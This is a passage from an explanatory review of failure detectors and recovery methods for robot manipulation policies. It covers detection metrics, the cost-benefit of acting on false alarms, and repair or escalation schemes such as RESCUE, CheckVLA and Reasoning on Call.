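where time runs from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end. If a detector catches one failure at 0.2 and another at 0.5 and misses a third, the average is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.57. A detector could get a perfect zero by always raising an alarm at the start, so Seligmann and colleagues plot this average against *precision*, the share of alarms that were right, for every useful threshold. The area under the curve is the final score, AUCPDT, and lower is better. It needs no one to decide when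 a failure began, which is hard to say if the policy drops a block and tries again.

Their detector raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high. The first is chunk disagreement divided by how far the chunk moves the gripper, so a 1 cm change of plan counts for more during a delicate insertion than during a fast reach. The second measures how far the policy's last-layer features lie from those in its training data. Neither score needs examples of failure, and together they add about 1 ms to a π0.5 call. However, the feature score requires a pass through the training data, which the user of a downloaded policy may not have.

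Seligmann and colleagues ran about 80 episodes on each of six real tasks. With π0.5, the AUCPDT was:

| Task | STAC | Disagreement | Features | Either (VLA-FAIL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Drawer | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| **Mean of six tasks** | **0.37** | **0.31** | **0.33** | **0.31** |

The disagreement score works best when the robot's motion becomes jerky, and the feature score works best when the robot repeats the same failed attempt. Combining them protects against choosing the wrong one, but on average the combination is no better here than the disagreement score alone. Both scores can miss a robot that moves smoothly but doesn't follow its instruction.

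The new measure changes some rankings. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes, STAC was almost perfectly accurate with a smaller policy called X-VLA. But STAC's alarms came late, so its AUCPDT was 0.31, worse than VLA-FAIL's 0.18.

### Which signal suits which policy

In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) applied the same action limits to two policies on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The commanded position had to stay inside the 512-pixel workspace and could change by at most 30 pixels per step. Over 200 episodes each, a diffusion policy exceeded the 30-pixel limit 772 times and VQ-BeT exceeded it 1,847 times. VQ-BeT builds its actions from a fixed set of learned codes, so its commands can jump when the code changes, while a diffusion policy smooths its motion as it removes noise.

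Clipping these commands changed the success rate from 58% to 57% for the diffusion policy and from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT, differences well within what chance could produce. Gupta also tested ACT on a two-armed robot, where clipping lowered the success rate from 62% to 56%. With only 50 episodes per condition, the true loss could be 20 points.

Gupta then calculated how well different signals separate failed episodes from successful ones (AUROC, in %):

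| Signal | Diffusion policy, PushT | VQ-BeT, PushT | ACT, two arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals of direction | 79 | 93 | 91 |
| Jerk | 41 | 88 | 69 |
| Speed violations | 41 | 69 | 52 |

Reversals help predict failure for all three policies, since a policy that keeps changing direction is probably not making progress. Jerk is a good predictor for VQ-BeT but not for the diffusion policy, which tends to move smoothly even when it fails. Speed violations are a weak predictor of failure, and for the diffusion policy they were slightly more common in successful episodes, perhaps because those contain larger, less hesitant motions.

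Gupta calls this a blind spot of speed checks. It is a reason not to use them to detect task failure, but a speed limit near a person's hand is worth enforcing whether or not the task succeeds.

The table uses signals from whole episodes, so it doesn't show how well they give early warning of failure. It also includes only one trained model per architecture, and ACT had a different task. Architecture alone is probably not enough to predict which detector will work best. X-VLA and π0.5 both use flow matching, but in Seligmann and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus tests, STAC was the most accurate of six detectors with X-VLA and the least accurate with π0.5.

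### When only the picture changes

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the images that OpenVLA received in five LIBERO tasks without changing the simulated world. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. At the start of an episode, nothing on the table has moved, so a collision guard with exact positions would give the same result with or without the rectangle. The policy's internal features change immediately because they are computed from the image.

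Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on one layer's features to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed episodes with the rectangle, it ranked those steps above earlier ones 97% of the time. The rectangle is present in all of these frames, so the classifier could not have got this score just by detecting it. But the steps before a failure also come late in the episode, and the classifier may have learned to recognise late steps instead. It had also trained on episodes with the same tasks and starting positions.

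When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering part of it, without retraining the classifier, the figure fell to 69%. Much of what the classifier had learned therefore did not carry over to another kind of image change.

The policy never failed in the 100 episodes with changed colours, which is odd because it failed 43 times with unaltered images. If the result holds up, these episodes offer a direct test of a detector, because any warning in them would be a response to the picture and not to a coming failure.

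With unaltered images, the classifier still produced 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some may have been correct, since the policy also fails on such images. Many of the rest are due to the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set at the 95th percentile of single-step scores. An episode with hundreds of steps has hundreds of chances to cross it. A conformal threshold on each episode's peak score accounts for all those chances together.

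## RESCUE: when acting on an alarm lowers the cost of the task

Acting on alarms can make a robot worse at its job even if the detector is accurate, because some alarms are false and others come too late. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether acting on a monitor's alarms lowers the cost of completing a task. The paper applies this method to existing detectors in simulation, where the same moment can be replayed with different responses.

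### Restarting from the same moment

The software runs an ordinary episode and saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy at each chunk boundary. It then goes back to each saved moment and finishes the episode several times with each of two responses:

- **Continue:** the policy carries on as before.
- **Recover:** the arm freezes, releases anything it was gripping, pulls back and returns control to the policy. This fixed script takes 20 or 30 steps.

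Small random changes to the arm's actions make the restarts differ. All of them keep the original 220-step deadline, so a recovery leaves the policy less time for the task.

A moment counts as recoverable if at least one response has an estimated chance of success of 50% or more. The *recoverability horizon* is the last such moment in an episode:

$$H = \max\Big\{t : \max_{a}\, P(\text{success before the deadline} \mid s_t, a) \ge 0.5\Big\}$$

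Here *s*ₜ is the saved state and *a* is the response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimate the probability cautiously because each estimate rests on few restarts. With four restarts, at least three must succeed. Near 50%, they run 16 restarts, and at least ten must succeed.

The experiments included 1,562 recorded episodes, 262 of which were failures, and 128,340 restarts. The main tests used 481 task variants from LIBERO-Plus for each of two policies. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 and π0.5 on 55. Two further tests weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions.

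### Which failures were still recoverable

| Test | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, 14 of the 66 failures had a recoverable moment if the policy continued, and 34 had one if the script was also available. The other 32 had none, so even an immediate alarm could not have reliably rescued them with either response.

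The chance to recover often ends early. In the 14 failures that the policy could have rescued by continuing, it ended at a median of step 44, about two seconds into an 11-second episode. When the robot later dropped an object, the chance ended a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a detector that responds only to visible mistakes will often be too late.

With noisy actions, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures, probably because many of these failures were bad luck and the unchanged policy often succeeded on another try. The script uses up part of the remaining time and may release an object the robot was holding well. With π0.5, it left the number of recoverable failures unchanged but moved the median horizon from step 90 to step 70.

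An earlier alarm isn't always better. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-tested 20 failures with 32 restarts at every saved moment. In eight of them, the chance of success with the script fell over time and then rose again. Delay usually lowers success, though. In a test with injected failures, *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) reports that starting a different recovery method 40 steps later lowered success from 73.3% to 58.3%.

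### The break-even false-alarm rate

A simpler response is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. RESCUE assigns a cost of 1 to a reset and a cost of 0.1 to the robot time in a median successful episode. That episode takes 97 steps with OpenVLA-OFT, so the cost per step is *c* = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103.

Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail and *C* the expected cost of completing a task if nobody ever stops the robot. Every attempt costs running time, and a failed one also costs a reset and another try. With an average attempt length of *T̄*,

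$$C = c\,\bar T + p\,(1 + C), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{c\,\bar T + p}{1-p}$$

In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, *p* is 0.1372 and *C* is 0.2972.

An alarm in an attempt that would fail saves only the remaining running time, because the robot will need a reset anyway. If the attempt would have run until step *T*_f and the alarm comes at step *t*_d, the saving is *c*(*T*_f − *t*_d). A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt but saves the time the robot would have needed to finish. If it comes at step *t*_fa of an episode that would have ended at step *T*_s, the net cost is 1 + *C* − *c*(*T*_s − *t*_fa).

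Let *d* be the share of failures that the monitor catches. The savings and the costs balance at a false-alarm rate *f*\* that satisfies

$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f^*\,\big[1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})\big]$$

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}$$

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work this out for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time. It caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Its false alarms came at step 61.9 on average, in episodes that would have ended at step 116. Therefore

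$$f^* = \frac{0.1372}{0.8628}\cdot\frac{0.879 \times 0.00103 \times 87}{1 + 0.297 - 0.056} \approx 0.0101$$

Acting on the monitor's alarms lowers the cost per completed task only if the monitor raises a false alarm in fewer than 1.01% of the episodes that would have succeeded. Its threshold was set for a target of 5%, but the rate on new episodes was 7.25%, so acting on the alarms raised the cost per completed task by 0.0835 resets, or 28%. With π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

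The margin is so small because stopping a failure 87 steps early saves only 0.09 resets, while a false alarm adds 1.24. It therefore takes about 14 correct alarms to offset one false alarm.

Even a perfect detector that caught every failure at the first step would save only 220 steps, or 0.227 resets, per failure. There are also 6.3 successful attempts for every failed one, so it could afford a false-alarm rate of about

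$$\frac{0.227}{6.3 \times 1.24} \approx 2.9\%$$

The exact limit depends on when the false alarms come and how long the interrupted episodes would have lasted. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give ranges of 2.78–3.32% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.02–2.39% for π0.5.

### What a reset costs

These limits depend on the assumption that a reset costs as much as ten successful episodes of robot time. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues raised the cost of a median successful episode from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, the extra cost of acting on the simple monitor's alarms fell from 0.0870 to 0.0551 resets, but acting on them never lowered the cost of the task.

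In this model, the extra cost falls linearly as robot time becomes more expensive. If the trend continues beyond the tested prices, the extra cost reaches zero when a successful episode costs about 1.3 times as much as a reset, and above that ratio the monitor would save money.

Some real resets fall below this threshold. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, timed an SO-101 arm and its operator while the arm moved a cube between a table and a tray. A reset that the robot requested took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, and a median successful placement took 23.8 seconds. If a second of human time counts the same as a second of robot time, the reset is equivalent to about 0.37 placements, well below the threshold. If human time counts for more than about twice as much, the reset exceeds the threshold. Resetting a cluttered kitchen would also take far longer than moving one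 cube.

Even a quick reset helps only if it improves the robot's chances of success. Telrandhe and Sharma tested a rule that called a person after two failures in a row. Placement attempts right after a failed placement succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the rule had little room to improve results. The robot needed 57 seconds per success with the rule and 50 without it, though with only five sessions the difference could be due to chance.

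### Good detection scores without lower costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five kinds of monitor in 15 combinations of monitor and test set. They checked each combination against five detection and timing measures: three versions of AUROC, AUCPDT (the measure from Seligmann and colleagues), and the share of alarms that came before the recoverability horizon. The monitors did better than the reference value in 61 of the 75 checks. But stopping and resetting on their alarms did not lower the cost of the task, compared with never intervening, in any of the 15 combinations.

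The 75 checks overlap, so they are not independent evidence. A monitor passed the cost test only if its confidence interval excluded the reference value, so failing doesn't prove that it raised costs. Sampling disagreement with π0.5 nearly broke even, with an estimated extra cost of 0.0235 resets and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

Some of the good detection scores reflect run length. All 262 failures lasted until the 220-step limit, while successful episodes usually ended much sooner. A score that only counts the chunks executed so far separates failures from successes with an AUROC of 100%, but it is useless early in a run. When the simple monitor was limited to the early part of each episode, its AUROC fell from 97.9% to 63.7%.

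False-alarm rates also exceeded their targets on new data. A detector modelled on SAFE, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, raised alarms in 26.5% of successful episodes on tasks it had not trained on. Acting on its alarms added about 0.5 resets per completed task. A conformal guarantee would not have covered these tasks.

Choosing the threshold to minimise cost didn't produce a clear saving either. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the lowest-cost threshold raised no alarms on the test data.

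Acting on a monitor's alarms can lower the cost of a task when failures are common. In the tests with noisy actions, intervening on the SAFE-style detector's alarms had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.0431 resets per task, in a test where the policy failed 34% of the time. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) in the break-even formula was 0.52 in that test, compared with 0.16 in the main test.

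Acting on alarms can add resets even when the policy fails often. With strong noise, the policy failed in 87 of 150 episodes. A detector that caught every failure on time could have had a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% without adding resets. The simple monitor's false-alarm rate was 9.68%, but it missed some failures and caught others late, so acting on its alarms added 0.26 resets per task.

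### Adding the cost of damage

Every failure in RESCUE is a timeout in a simulator, so a broken glass or an injured hand costs nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose that each failure also causes damage worth *D* resets on average and that stopping the robot prevents a share *s* of it. This is an illustration, not a result from RESCUE. The break-even rate becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,\big[c\,(T_f - t_d) + sD\big]}{1 + C + \frac{p}{1-p}D - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}$$

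The extra term in the denominator is there because a replacement attempt can fail and cause damage too. With the simple monitor's figures from the OpenVLA-OFT test, the formula gives:

| Average damage per failure (resets) | Break-even rate if a stop prevents all of it (%) | Break-even rate if a stop prevents half (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
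| 1 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 17.8 |

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% is justified once the average failure does damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, if every detected failure is stopped in time. The average would be that high if, for example, one failure in 100 did damage equivalent to 60 resets and the rest did none. If half of the damage happens before the alarm, the threshold rises to about 1.3 resets.

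So a fairly small risk of damage can change whether a monitor is worth using. But this monitor detects when an arm has stopped making progress, and many collisions happen while the arm is moving normally. It could therefore prevent well under half of the damage, and a collision guard may prevent more.

### Responses that keep the attempt going

A false alarm adds much less to the cost of the task if the robot doesn't have to start again. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the same alarms to start the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. In the main tests, the task's cost was still not clearly lower than with no intervention.

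As with the barrier filters, what matters for such responses is the share *r* of failures that they rescue and the share *l* of successes that they ruin. A response raises the success rate when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,l, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{l}{r+l}$$

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this condition on language-model agents. Their failure detector had an AUROC of 94%, yet acting on its warnings lowered one agent's success on a question-answering benchmark by about 26 points. In a pilot test with another agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. At those rates, intervening should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and intervening raised its success by 2.8 points in the full test.

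A detector can also learn to predict how much an intervention would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed language-model agents from the same state with and without an intervention. On ALFWorld, training a detector on the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure cut its average loss relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

For robots, Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tried a very simple response. When a small network on the policy's internal features predicts failure, the arm retraces its recent motion and the policy tries again. Retracing does not put displaced objects back. They tested three policies on LIBERO, with the same time limit with and without the method:

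| Policy | Success in the Long suite, without → with (%) | Change in the other three suites (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 61.0 → 68.4 | −0.2 to +5.1 |
| π0-FAST | 85.3 → 92.4 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| π0.5 | 94.7 → 96.3 | +0.2 to +1.2 |

The gains are largest where failures are common, as the condition predicts. In the Object suite, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, so ruining 1% of successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. The gains also depend on the settings; with a lower alarm threshold and longer retreats, success in the Long suite fell 1.9 points below that of π0.5 alone.

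### CheckVLA: replacing the rest of a chunk

After retracing, the policy makes a new attempt, but a robot can also correct a chunk of actions while executing it. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict how the camera images should change if the remaining actions work as planned. If an object slips out of the gripper, the new images stop matching the prediction. When the mismatch passes a calibrated threshold, the software calls the policy again and replaces the rest of the chunk.

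The new call takes about three control steps, during which the arm keeps running the old actions. The software makes the new chunk begin with those same actions so that the arm doesn't jerk when it switches. The larger the mismatch, the further the new chunk can depart from the old plan.

Liu and colleagues tested the repair on RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark for mobile robots. They disturbed the robot, for instance by pushing an object, and restarted from the first alarm with different repairs. A single CheckVLA repair rescued 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Waiting for the next regular policy call rescued 7.4% and ruined 4.8%.

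In runs without added disturbances, CheckVLA raised success from 61.4% to 68.9%. It rescued 21.6% of failures and ruined 2.7% of successes, so by the condition above it should help whenever the policy fails in more than about 11% of episodes. Replacing chunks at fixed intervals raised success only to 64.8%, despite making 2.3 replacements per episode compared with CheckVLA's 0.44. The gain so depends on when and how the software replaces chunks, not just on extra policy calls.

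The comparison with images also catches mistakes made when the policy's uncertainty is low, which FIPER can miss. Episodes with low policy uncertainty but a high risk score from the world model made up a quarter of all episodes and 48% of the failures.

Liu and colleagues examined 140 of the failures that remained in the tests with disturbances. The alarm was missing or too late in 31% of them, and in another 24% it was too late to recover by the time the new chunk was ready. In 14%, the alarm was correct but the policy produced the wrong action, which better detection can't fix. All of these results come from simulation.

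### Reasoning on Call: asking a larger model for help

If the policy itself can't produce a better action, an alarm can call a more capable model. Cen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on Call*, combine a robot policy with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that reviews the situation only at certain moments. A separate monitor splits the task into steps, estimates progress within the current step and proposes the next one. Three events trigger a review:

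- Progress falls, stalls or swings back and forth.
- The monitor wants to move on to the next step.
- The policy is about to close the gripper on an object or release one.

The larger model can let the policy continue, shorten the action chunk, adjust the gripper's position or take control. It can also keep the robot on an unfinished step or choose a different next step. After a false alarm, it can approve the original action, so the alarm causes a pause and some extra computation instead of a lost attempt.

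Cen and colleagues tested the system on RMBench, a set of nine simulated tasks that require the robot to remember earlier events, with 100 runs per task. They also ran 30 trials per set-up on a real SO-101 arm:

| Set-up | RMBench success (%) | Real-arm successes (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 5.9 | 9 |
| With past images | 14.7 | – |
| With past images and the monitor | 63.7 | 17 |
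| With reviews by the larger model | 98.1 | 22 |

Reviews by the larger model raised success on RMBench from 63.7% to 98.1%, cutting failures by about 95%. This is a far larger reduction than any reset or scripted recovery in this section achieved, although the policies and tasks are different. On the real arm, the increase from 17 to 22 successes could easily be due to chance.

The gain can't be credited to the alarms alone, because the larger model also reviews grasps and releases when nothing has gone wrong and can take over from the policy. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly and succeeded in 71.9% of runs, so part of the gain probably comes from adding a second capable controller.

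Selective reviews also save computation. The system used about 2.9 million tokens per episode and had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 8.3 million tokens and 75.6% for a system in which GPT-6 Astra repeatedly reviewed the policy's actions. It still uses a lot of computation, and the robot has to delay the affected actions until the model responds.

The failures on the real arm mostly involved difficult grasps. The larger model was called but could not infer from the images how to correct the grip, so a more accurate alarm would not have helped.
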